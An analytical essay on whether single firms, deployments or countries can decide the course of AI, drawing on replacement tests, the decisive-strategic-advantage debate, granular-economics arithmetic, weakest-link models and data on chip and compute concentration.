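# Can a few firms, deployments or countries determine the path of AI?

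## What would it mean for a few cases to decide the path of AI?

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and those companies answer to a few governments. Forecasters and policymakers disagree about how much depends on any one of these actors. Some think that one company's system, one widely used product or one country's policy could change the aggregate trajectory of AI, meaning how worldwide totals or outcomes, such as computing power, adoption or risk, change over time. Others think that competitors and other governments would soon offset any one actor's effect.

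A firm's influence on the path of AI depends on how quickly others could replace it, as well as on its size. If a firm sold half of the world's AI services, but rivals could take over all of its customers within three months, its closure would remove at most an eighth of one year's supply. A supplier with a tiny share of the industry's revenue could matter more if it were the only maker of a material that goes into every AI chip. If a newcomer would need two years to learn to make the material, the supplier's closure would stop all AI chip production for two years, less whatever time existing stocks could cover.

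The Japanese company Nittobo is a real case close to the small supplier. It controls roughly 90% of the world market for T-glass, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026). T-glass is a glass-fibre cloth that expands very little when heated, and manufacturers build it into the substrates on which AI chips sit. Nittobo is tripling capacity at its Fukushima plant, but Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* forecast no relief from the shortage before 2027, and TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) put the date for glass-fibre cloth at mid-2027. In January 2026 DIGITIMES reported that a rival, the Taiwanese firm Fulltech, was moving into high-margin glass fibre because of the shortages. So Nittobo looks very hard to replace within a year or two, but probably replaceable within ten.

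### The replacement test

A pivotal case is a firm, deployment or jurisdiction that would have changed the overall outcome substantially and lastingly by choosing differently, even after others had reacted. Applying this definition means estimating what would have happened without the case, including how rivals, customers and governments would have responded, and how long the difference would have lasted. The firm with half the market is clearly not pivotal. Nittobo is pivotal if "lastingly" means two years and probably not if it means ten, so any claim that a case is pivotal needs a time span.

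MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, supply algebra for this kind of comparison. Take some feature of the world that an event helps to bring about. Let V be the total value the feature contributes and T the time it lasts, given the event, and let ΔV and ΔT be the differences the event makes to each, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

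- persistence is T
- contingency is ΔT/T, the share of the feature's duration that depends on the event
- significance is ΔV/ΔT, the average value per unit of time during the extra time

ΔV is the product of persistence, contingency and significance. In the worked example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. The event makes it exist in all four periods instead of only the second and third. Persistence is therefore 4, and contingency is 1/2 because two of the four periods depend on the event. Significance is the average value of those two periods, (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. The product is 9, the total value of periods one and four.

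Capability or adoption can be used in place of value in this arithmetic. Suppose a company releases a new capability that people will use for ten years, and a rival would have released the same thing three months later. Persistence is ten years, but contingency is only 0.25/10, or 2.5%, so the company has changed very little even though it introduced something important and lasting.

If there is a 5% chance that no rival would have produced the capability during those ten years, and a 95% chance that one would have produced it three months later, the expected difference is 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.74 years. Two thirds of that comes from the 5% case. An actor can therefore matter in expectation even if others would almost certainly replace it, mostly because of the small chance that they would not.

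This version of the framework works best when an event changes how long something lasts. Many choices about AI change what a system is like but not its timing. A safety rule, for example, may make every product somewhat less dangerous without delaying any of them. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues sketch an alternative in which contingency is ΔV/V, the share of the total value that depends on the event. This fits the question better, though they concede it is harder to estimate.

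### Kinds of case and kinds of outcome

The cases that might decide the path of AI are firms, deployments and jurisdictions. The firms are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time, and their suppliers. The developers mostly buy compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same power. A deployment may be one product used by a very large number of people, or one installation in a place where a great deal depends on it, such as an army or an AI company's own research department. A jurisdiction may be a country, a bloc such as the European Union, or a single state within a federation.

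A case could also change different outcomes: the pace of progress, the level of capability that AI reaches, how widely people adopt it, who receives the gains, or how much risk the world runs. An interruption at Nittobo would affect the pace but have little obvious effect on the eventual level of capability. A country that taxed AI profits heavily might change who gains without slowing anyone down.

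Anthropic, a frontier developer, shows how a firm can be replaceable in one respect and hard to replace in another. In April 2026, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounted in *AI #166*, Google signed a contract that let the US military put its models to "all lawful use". Anthropic had refused the military's terms and was still officially designated a supply chain risk. Its refusal did not deprive the military of a capable model, because Google agreed to provide one. Yet the White House was deploying Anthropic's Claude Mythos widely at the time, and was in effect blocking the company's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to about 120, partly because officials feared that the government's own supply would run short. Officials evidently did not think another model could substitute for Mythos.

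Seven months later, rival models looked like closer substitutes, at least on general tests. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis only at its most expensive setting. It tied with its rivals at 62 points one setting lower.

Models with equal scores can behave differently in use, however. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, had commercial models analyse 91 model policies with identical rubrics, then repeated the test on 883 other documents about AI governance. xAI's Grok typically put more than 70% of its analytical weight on a single aspect of a bill, such as national security. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a bill had several goals.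 An agency that switched from one of these to Grok would process as many documents as before but might overlook their audit provisions. The gap may close with the next update, and the study does not show whether it comes from training or product design. Still, the results suggest that a vendor can affect what AI does even if it has little effect on how much AI is used.

Two features of the AI industry make replacement faster than it would be in glass cloth. One is the availability of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies, so changing its mind later has a limited effect. The other is diffusion more generally. Technology, or the knowledge needed to build it, spreads from leaders to others as staff change employers, researchers publish, and competitors study each other's products. The long debate about whether one actor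 could determine the future of AI has mostly been about how far diffusion can be relied on.

### From world domination to imitation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages that are "sufficient to enable [an actor] to achieve complete world domination", even if the actor never does so. He was concerned that a small initial lead might become very large during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating.

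Objections came at once in an online discussion of the relevant chapter, hosted by Katja Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought that others would sooner confiscate the assets of an economically dominant firm than let it seize theirs, which is a rougher version of the replacement test's "after others had reacted". He made an exception for very fast and surprising changes. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Grace added a lasting distinction between a country and a small group within its project. The United States might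 have been able to dominate the world with its first atomic bombs, but a small group inside the project would have found that very hard.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead could become decisive without any sudden jump. Kokotajlo accepted the sceptics' picture of the future as something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many competing projects, but argued that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state of the day could have conquered the entire world of 30 years before. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, could have destroyed whole fleets of older ships. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, and technology projects quite often have leads of that length.

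Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that one project can be ahead of every other even if the others together discover far more. In the model, each project can use every published innovation plus those it has kept to itself, so the project with the most unpublished innovations leads. Keeping innovations private requires secrecy and money. Kokotajlo noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb, and that AI companies can run for years on investors' money. Kokotajlo put the chance of a project gaining a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

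Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), writing that it had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leader has 90 private ideas that the runner-up lacks, and the runner-up gains 30 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If published research speeds up tenfold for everyone while the private gap stays at 90, the runner-up gains 300 ideas a year and closes the gap in under four months. The leader would need 900 private ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo's own comparison was with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, but if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks quickly.

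This correction matters because people still cite the 2019 post for the claim that gradual progress can produce decisive leads. That remains possible, but the correction removes the main reason for thinking it likely, because general progress shortens the leader's head start more when research is more widely spread. Concentrated research would weaken this effect, and Kokotajlo's review suggested that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. Christiano had agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight a government if it can capture one through lobbying and other means.

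Economic history supports the view that leads erode. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, the four industries usually credited with making the United States the leading economy, and found that American firms had pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations. Being first predicted little about who gained most. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats copying as the most convincing objection to its own case for lasting dominance. It notes that OpenAI, just by announcing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made such systems easier for others to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

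Whether history is a guide depends partly on how much the coming technology differs from earlier ones. Much of the recent debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can. OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar, requiring only that systems outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, contrasts two positions. If AGI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, rivals invest and imitate, and the main uncertainty is how long they take. Otherwise, an early leader might entrench itself for good, and Sytsma models how economic feedback alone could bring that about.

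The definition of a pivotal case requires much less than world domination. A government could delay AI everywhere by some years, or establish a safety practice that every developer then keeps, without dominating anyone. Small early events may be enough where there is path dependence, which means that the final outcome depends on the order of early events, including accidental ones. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest that small changes in incentives or regulation could have large effects of this kind on AI development. They offer this possibility as a reason for research and have not measured the effects.

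Whether a particular firm, product or country can decide the path of AI depends on several questions. The first is how much of the total it accounts for, and whether the total changes when it does. Market shares and measures built from them, such as the Herfindahl index of concentration, help answer this. They don't show how soon others could supply the same thing, or whether their version would be equivalent in the ways that matter, which is the second question. The third is whether leads in AI grow or shrink as research speeds up. The last is whether, if one deployment or law did change the world's course, the change would survive the efforts of everyone with a reason to undo it.

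## When does a total depend on a few of its parts?

How far a total moves when one of its parts stumbles depends on that part's share, and on whether the other parts stumble at the same time. Take an industry in which each firm's output typically rises or falls by σ percent a year for reasons of its own, such as a strike or a failed product. A firm with share w then moves the industry's total by w × σ. If the firms' accidents are independent, they partly cancel. Their variances (volatility squared) add up, so the total's variance is σ² times the sum of the squared shares. That sum is the Herfindahl index, H, which is 1 for a monopoly and near 0 when there are many small firms. Taking the square root gives:

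volatility of the total = σ × √H

Suppose σ is 20%. With 100 equal firms, H is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the total typically moves by 2% a year. If five firms instead have 15% each and the other 95 split the remaining 25% equally, H rises to about 0.113, its square root is 0.336, and the total moves by about 6.7%. The total is more than three times as volatile, although the number of firms and σ haven't changed. The 95 small firms together contribute less than 1% of the variance, so a forecaster could ignore them and watch the five large ones.

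### Large firms and the business cycle

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) used this formula to argue that much of the business cycle comes from shocks to individual large firms, the "grains" of the economy. This claim is called the granular hypothesis. Economists had usually assumed that such shocks cancel out across an economy. With a million equal firms, each with a volatility of 12%, output would move by only 0.012% a year, compared with actual fluctuations of around 1%. But firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which doubling the size threshold halves the number of firms above it. Volatility then shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N as the number of firms N grows, far more slowly than the 1/√N of equal firms. In simulations of a million such firms, the median value of √H was 12%, which gives a volatility of about 1.4%.

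To test this, Gabaix took the 100 largest US firms in each year from 1951 to 2008, leaving out oil, energy and finance. He calculated how far each firm's growth in sales per worker departed from the group's average, weighted that difference by the firm's sales relative to GDP, and added up the results. The sum explained about a third of the variation in the growth of GDP per head.

The clearest single case is the ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970. The company's sales fell by 31%, and its productivity growth fell 20.5 points behind its industry's. Its sales had been about 2.5% of GDP, so the direct effect was about 0.5% of GDP. GDP growth that year was 3 points below its average, so the strike accounts for about a sixth of the shortfall, or half if one accepts Gabaix's multiplier of three for knock-on effects.

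In 1971, however, General Motors' sales rebounded by 36%. The strike had a substantial effect on the total but not a lasting one, so it does not meet the definition of a pivotal case. The formula measures how much a total varies from year to year, not the level it eventually reaches.

It also leaves out replacement. If rivals quickly supply 90% of whatever a firm stops supplying after an accident, the accident's effect on the total shrinks by 90%, and the 6.7% in the example becomes 0.67%. Gabaix partly checked for this by looking at whether large firms' growth rates were negatively correlated, as they would be if the firms' good and bad years mostly came from customers switching between them. Among the top 100 firms, the correlations were slightly positive, between 0.02 and 0.07. This is reassuring for a whole economy, where a carmaker and a supermarket don't compete for the same customers,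 but it is much weaker evidence about frontier developers, whose customers can switch between them.

### How well has the hypothesis held up?

Later work has mostly reduced Gabaix's estimate. The formula with a single σ assumes that large and small firms are equally volatile in percentage terms. Yeh (2021), in *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?*, used confidential census data on all US employers and found that volatility declines steeply as firms grow. When the calculation accounts for this, shocks to individual firms explain at most 15% of US economic fluctuations, compared with about 35% in earlier studies.

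In *Debunking the granular origins of aggregate fluctuations*, Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2018) reran Gabaix's regressions without his cap on extreme movements in productivity. The share of aggregate fluctuations explained fell from 43% to 17%, and it fell to 7% when they also compared each firm with the whole sample instead of the largest firms. They find it paradoxical to test a theory about large shocks on data in which the largest shocks are capped. In their version, shocks to firms' investment explained more, at 18%.

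Their objection is reasonable, but they seem to overstate how much Gabaix trimmed the data. They describe the trimming as overwriting the top and bottom fifths of all observations, whereas Gabaix's text describes capping deviations larger than 20%, which would affect far fewer observations. A cap also made sense because AT&T's sales per worker appeared to jump by 39% when it spun off two businesses in 1996, a change that had little to do with productivity. Yeh's 15% is probably the best guide to the direct effect in the United States because it comes from the most complete data.

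A firm's indirect effects on a total may be larger than the direct effect of its size. In *Firms, Destinations, and Aggregate Fluctuations*, di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean (2014) broke down the sales growth of all French firms from 1990 to 2007 and found that firm-specific events mattered about as much to the total as events common to a sector or country. They also found that links between firms, through which one company's trouble reaches its customers and suppliers, were about three times as important as the direct effect of size. So a ranking by size would miss some of the firms that matter most, such as the T-glass maker Nittobo, which would hardly register in a Herfindahl index of the AI industry's revenue.

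### When everyone stumbles together

The formula fails if accidents are not independent. If every pair of actors has the same correlation ρ, the volatility of the total becomes σ × √(H + ρ(1 − H)). The term ρ(1 − H) doesn't shrink as the number of actors grows.

*Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks* (Foerster, Sarte and Watson, 2008) divided US industrial production from 1972 to 2007 into 117 sectors, of which the largest four made up 20% of the total. The total's growth had a standard deviation of 5.8%. Setting the covariances between sectors to zero reduced this to 1.9%, so most of the volatility came from sectors moving together. The few large sectors could not have been the main cause, because giving every sector the same weight made the total slightly more volatile.

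The average correlation between sectors was 0.27 in the first part of the period studied, up to 1983. If the 100 firms in the example had the same correlation, volatility would be 10.5% with equal firms and 11.9% with unequal ones. Concentration would then add only about an eighth to volatility, whereas it more than tripled volatility when accidents were independent.

A correlation can also start with one actor, though. Foerster and colleagues used a model of who buys from whom to separate economy-wide shocks from troubles that began in one sector and spread. They estimated that sector-specific shocks caused about 20% of the variation up to 1983 and about half of it afterwards. Conversely, a large firm's swings may look like the cause of a total's movement when an outside shock caused both. *From Macro to Micro* (2023), a study of export transactions from 1993 to 2020, found that larger exporters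 react more strongly than small ones to shocks that hit everybody.

In 2026, the largest buyers of AI data centres first changed their spending plans in the same direction, then in opposite directions. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for the year. Between January and July all four raised their plans, and the total rose from at least $640 billion to between $720 billion and $745 billion. By October, Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity, but Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, so the total hardly changed.

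The joint rise could have had a common cause, such as stronger demand for AI, or each firm could have been matching the others. If they were matching, one firm's decision might have set off the rest, and that firm would have been far more important than it would seem from its own budget. Economists call the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem, and Gabaix concedes that it has no general solution. The firms also borrow from the same lenders. Axios' *AI concentration is everywhere* (2026) reported projections that technology companies would issue over $1 trillion of debt during the year to pay for AI, so a loss of confidence among lenders could force all the firms to cut back at once.

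Shared suppliers also create correlated risks among their users. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a fault in one widely used model simultaneously hits every company that has deployed it. Insurers can absorb a large loss at one client much more easily than simultaneous losses at thousands. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) adds that no single firm can see this dependency from its own position or remove it with its own controls.

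Suppose 100 equal companies rely on four models, 25 companies to each, and all their accidents come from the models. The Herfindahl index (H) across companies is 0.01, so the formula suggests a volatility of 2%. But the accidents have only four independent sources, each with a quarter of the total. H across models is 0.25, and because volatility scales with the square root of H, the volatility is 10%. Anyone measuring concentration therefore needs to determine the level at which accidents happen before counting shares.

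### The fastest grower

Shares also change, and a small part of a total can come to dominate it just by growing faster for long enough. Suppose a country has 5% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. At the start the others produce 19 times as much as the country does. Each year the ratio between them shifts in its favour by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.262. The country passes half of the total once 1.262 multiplied by itself t times reaches 19, so:

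t = ln 19 / ln 1.262 ≈ 12.6 years

The fast-growing country's share of world output rises from 5% to 14% after five years, 35% after ten and 85% after twenty. World growth is the average of the two growth rates weighted by share, so it rises from 4.35% at the start to 16.5% when the country reaches half of world output, and then approaches 30%. A country that started with 1% of world output would still pass half in just under 20 years, only about seven years later than the country that started with 5%.

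The same arithmetic applies to any sum, including the world's compute. A developer that started with 5% of it and tripled its stock every year, while everyone else doubled theirs, would hold half of it after a little over seven years.

All of this assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts. The condition for passing half is that the country's output multiplies 19 times more than everyone else's, and several things could prevent that:

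- **Slowing growth.** If the gap of 27 percentage points narrows by a tenth each year, the country's share levels off at about 38%. If growth falls to 3% after five years, the share stays at 14% for good.
- **Imitation.** If the others learn the country's methods after five years and start growing by 20%, the crossing comes after about 27 years instead of 13.
- **Resource limits.** By the time it passes half, the country produces about 28 times as much as at the start. Unless it becomes much more efficient, it needs something like 28 times the energy and materials.
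- **Trade.** Part of the country's spending goes to foreign suppliers, which raises growth elsewhere. Its own products may also become cheaper as they become abundant. If the quantity it produces rises by 30% a year but the relative price falls by 20%, the value rises by only 4%, and passing half takes about three centuries.

If growth instead sped up as the leader got bigger, the date would be earlier. The conditions for that are part of the question of how early leads grow.

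When the United States spends money on AI, some of the resulting growth occurs in other countries. In The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, economists' estimates of the share of US growth in 2025 that came directly from AI ranged from zero to 92%. They disagreed mostly about imports, because computer equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre and much of it comes from Asia. If $75 of every $100 goes to foreign suppliers, the spending directly adds only $25 to US output, and cancelling it would directly remove the same amount.

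Importing AI equipment does not make the US economy smaller. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reported a calculation that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. But the national accounts also add the same equipment as investment, and subtracting the imports cancels that entry.

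The larger a country's share of world output, the more an accident there affects the world total. A 20% fall in a country's production lowers world output by 1% if the country produces 5% of it, and by 10% if it produces half.

### Sum, best effort and weakest effort

So far every outcome has been a sum, in which each actor counts in proportion to its size. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that many shared outcomes work differently. Under the weakest-link rule, the outcome equals the smallest individual contribution, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when anyone's attempt might win a single overwhelming prize.

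Suppose three developers, A, B and C, make efforts of 10, 6 and 1. Effort may mean research, sales or caution, depending on the outcome in question.

| Change | Sum | Best effort | Weakest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| A falls from 10 to 5 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| B falls from 6 to 3 | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| C rises from 1 to 4 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

Under the sum, all three matter and A matters most. Under best effort, only A matters, and only to the extent that it exceeds B. Halving A's effort lowers the total by 4, because B's 6 then becomes the best. Under weakest effort, only C matters, even though it is the smallest by any ordinary measure. Raising C above 6 would achieve nothing more unless B also improved.

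The date a capability first exists depends on the fastest company. Suppose company A would reach it in 24 months, B in 27 and C in 60. Closing A alone would delay the capability by three months, however large A is, and closing B or C alone would cause no delay. Closing both A and B would delay it by three years. A law that bound both companies could therefore be pivotal even though neither company is pivotal by itself.

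Real research is less predictable, which usually makes the leader matter less. If five teams each have an independent 20% chance of success within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. With four teams, it is 59%.

Total adoption is a sum of user counts. If A, B and C have 100 million, 60 million and 10 million users, closing A lowers the total by at most 100 million, and by less if some of its users move to B or C, while C's contribution is small whatever it does.

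Some accident risks depend on the weakest safety effort. If one developer's carelessness is enough to cause a disaster, for example by letting its model help a terrorist make a pathogen, the caution of the others gives limited protection. The pivotal developer is then the least careful one whose model is capable enough to do the damage.

Few risks follow the pure rule exactly. Suppose ten careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and one reckless developer has a 20% chance, all independently. The total risk is about 27.6%. Making the reckless developer as careful as the rest reduces it to 10.5%, whereas closing one of the careful developers only reduces it to 26.9%. The reckless developer matters most by far, but the others still affect the total. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls such intermediate cases "weaker link", and those near the other extreme "better shot".

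The rules also affect how much people contribute. In Hirshleifer's analysis, people contribute too little to a shared good under the sum, because each can rely on the others. The problem is worse under best shot, where only the largest contribution counts. It is milder under weakest link, where anyone who slacks lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their part. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory in experiments where participants contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

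This may not apply directly to AI companies. Being first to a capability is profitable, so companies are more likely to race for it than to leave it to others. The optimistic result for weakest links also assumes that each actor suffers enough from a bad outcome to want to prevent it. A developer that profits from cutting corners while others bear most of the risk has little reason to do its part, so a single holdout can become a problem.

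Safety research fits Hirshleifer's theory better. Once somebody publishes a good method for preventing misuse, every developer can use it, so discovery depends on the best single effort, and companies have reason to wait for others to pay for it. But if one careless developer is enough to cause the harm, protection depends on the last capable developer to adopt the method, and that developer may well have had no part in discovering it.

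## How concentrated is the supply of AI?

AI depends on a chain of suppliers. Equipment makers build the machines that print circuits, chipmakers use them to produce processors and memory, cloud companies install the chips in data centres, and developers use the data centres to train and run models. Concentration is greatest near the start of the chain. In *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD, Jackson and Hogg (2025) report that three companies each have more than 80% of their world market: ASML in the most advanced chipmaking machines, TSMC in the manufacture of advanced AI chips, and Nvidia in graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. In cloud computing, chip-design software and the fast memory that AI chips need, the top three companies in each market together have more than 60%. Jackson and Hogg did not define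 these markets as a competition authority would, so the percentages are a rough guide.

### Machines, processors and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers need to draw the tiny circuits of the latest chips. Its rivals Nikon and Canon have not made the technology work. ASML would be very hard to replace, but if it closed, the effects would be gradual. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own as long as somebody maintained them, so chip output would stop growing before it began to fall.

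TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. TSMC's managers said in 2024 that 99% of AI chips used its technology. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If TSMC's factories had stopped for that whole year, the stock would have ended it at little more than a third of its actual size. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but a new factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC is therefore pivotal over two or three years, but less clearly so over ten, because Samsung and Intel already have much of the necessary knowledge.

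TSMC's investment decisions can also slow AI down, even without an accident. In 2023 and 2024, while spending on AI soared, TSMC and the main memory makers invested less than they had in 2022, because they had overbuilt after the pandemic and were afraid of doing it again. CNAS argues that those decisions limit how many AI chips the world can produce in 2026, because factories take so long to build. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, described its advanced capacity in November 2025 as "not enough, not enough, still not enough", and later said that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

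A bolder TSMC would not necessarily have removed the shortage. An AI chip needs a processor, memory and advanced packaging to join them, so the scarcest input limits production. The scarcest input was packaging in 2023, electricity for data centres in 2024 and 2025, and chips in 2026, with both processors and memory short. A company can be pivotal one year and have little effect the next because a different input has become the scarcest.

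Having several suppliers may not help much if none has spare capacity, as is the case with computer memory. More than 20 significant companies made memory in the 1990s, but repeated slumps have left three main ones: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix has over half of the market for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked type that sits beside the processor on an AI chip. If one supplier stopped producing, the other two could normally replace some of its output. But in 2026 all three were short of capacity, and the head of SK Hynix said the shortage could continue until 2030. When every factory is full, the remaining suppliers can't replace the lost output until someone builds another factory.

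Nvidia designs chips and pays others to manufacture them. Jackson and Hogg's figure of more than 80% covers only GPUs. Google and Amazon design other types of AI chips. When these are included, Nvidia's share of computing power falls to just over 60%, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of data from the research group Epoch AI. In China, Nvidia had an estimated 54% of the market in 2025 and Huawei 28%.

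Nvidia is probably easier to replace than TSMC. Its customers would have to adapt software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which could be slow and expensive. But Anthropic already rents large numbers of Google's and Amazon's chips alongside Nvidia's, so a frontier developer can work with several designs. TSMC's factories would still limit the total number of chips, but rivals could use any capacity that Nvidia gave up. Nvidia made a similar switch between its own products in March 2026, after regulatory uncertainty had held up sales of its H200 chip to China. It moved the H200's TSMC capacity to newer chips that OpenAI, Google and other American firms had ordered.

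### Who owns the computing power, and who uses it?

Hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. If the other three had equal shares and all remaining owners were small, the Herfindahl index of ownership was about 0.12, close to its value in the earlier example in which five firms had 15% each.

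Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips were sold from the revenue that chip sellers report, then allocates them to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities and reports the median. To add up different chips, it compares the maximum number of simple (8-bit) operations each can perform per second with that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, although the true ratio depends on the task. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China.

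Owners often rent their chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Google and Meta need much of theirs for other things, such as cloud customers and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and running models in December 2025:

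| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The quality of the evidence varies widely between rows. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, which Epoch converts into a number of chips using the chips' technical specifications and a guess about the mix of models. OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing leads to a similar estimate. For Anthropic, one of the main sources is an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Most of SpaceXAI's chips are in two well-documented sites in Memphis, so its range is narrow. The ranges for Google DeepMind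 and Meta are wide because nobody outside the parent companies knows how they divide their chips between the frontier laboratory and everything else. OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the researcher who made these estimates, concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the world total. Their share depends on how long new chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter of a year, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the share is 51%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models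 for their own customers, and counting that use could raise the share by up to 5 percentage points.

The distinction between owning and using compute matters for the replacement test. OpenAI used about 11% of the compute in operation. If it had closed in 2026, the owners of that compute would still have had the chips and would have found new customers quickly, since a shortage had pushed up rental prices by about 30%. In the same year, SpaceXAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. That was around half of the compute SpaceXAI had been using a few months earlier. The world's stock of compute therefore depends much less on any one developer than the table might suggest.

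A hyperscaler has more influence over which developer leads than over how much AI the world has. If it went bankrupt, its chips would still be there for a new owner to use, but while it owns them it chooses who gets them. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind. If Google refused to renew the contract, Anthropic would have to compete with everyone else looking for chips, and new data centres can take years to build. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic’s IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) argues that power is already moving from developers to Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon, because the three can profit whichever model a business chooses.

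### Could two developers take most of the compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the total. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI offers what it calls a naive illustration of where this could lead. If the two start with 20% and these growth rates continue, their share is multiplied by 4/3 every year:

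share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It also gives more than 100% after 5.6 years, which is impossible, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then.

The problem starts much earlier than that, because the world total includes the two developers. If their compute quadruples each year while the total only triples, everyone else's growth must slow down. In the illustration, everyone else's compute grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only about 1.3-fold in the fifth. Google and Meta would have to accept this slowdown while competing with the two developers. If everyone else kept tripling their compute instead, the two developers would have 34% of the total after two and a half years and 51% after five. The five-year share would still be a large increase, but far below the illustration's 84%.

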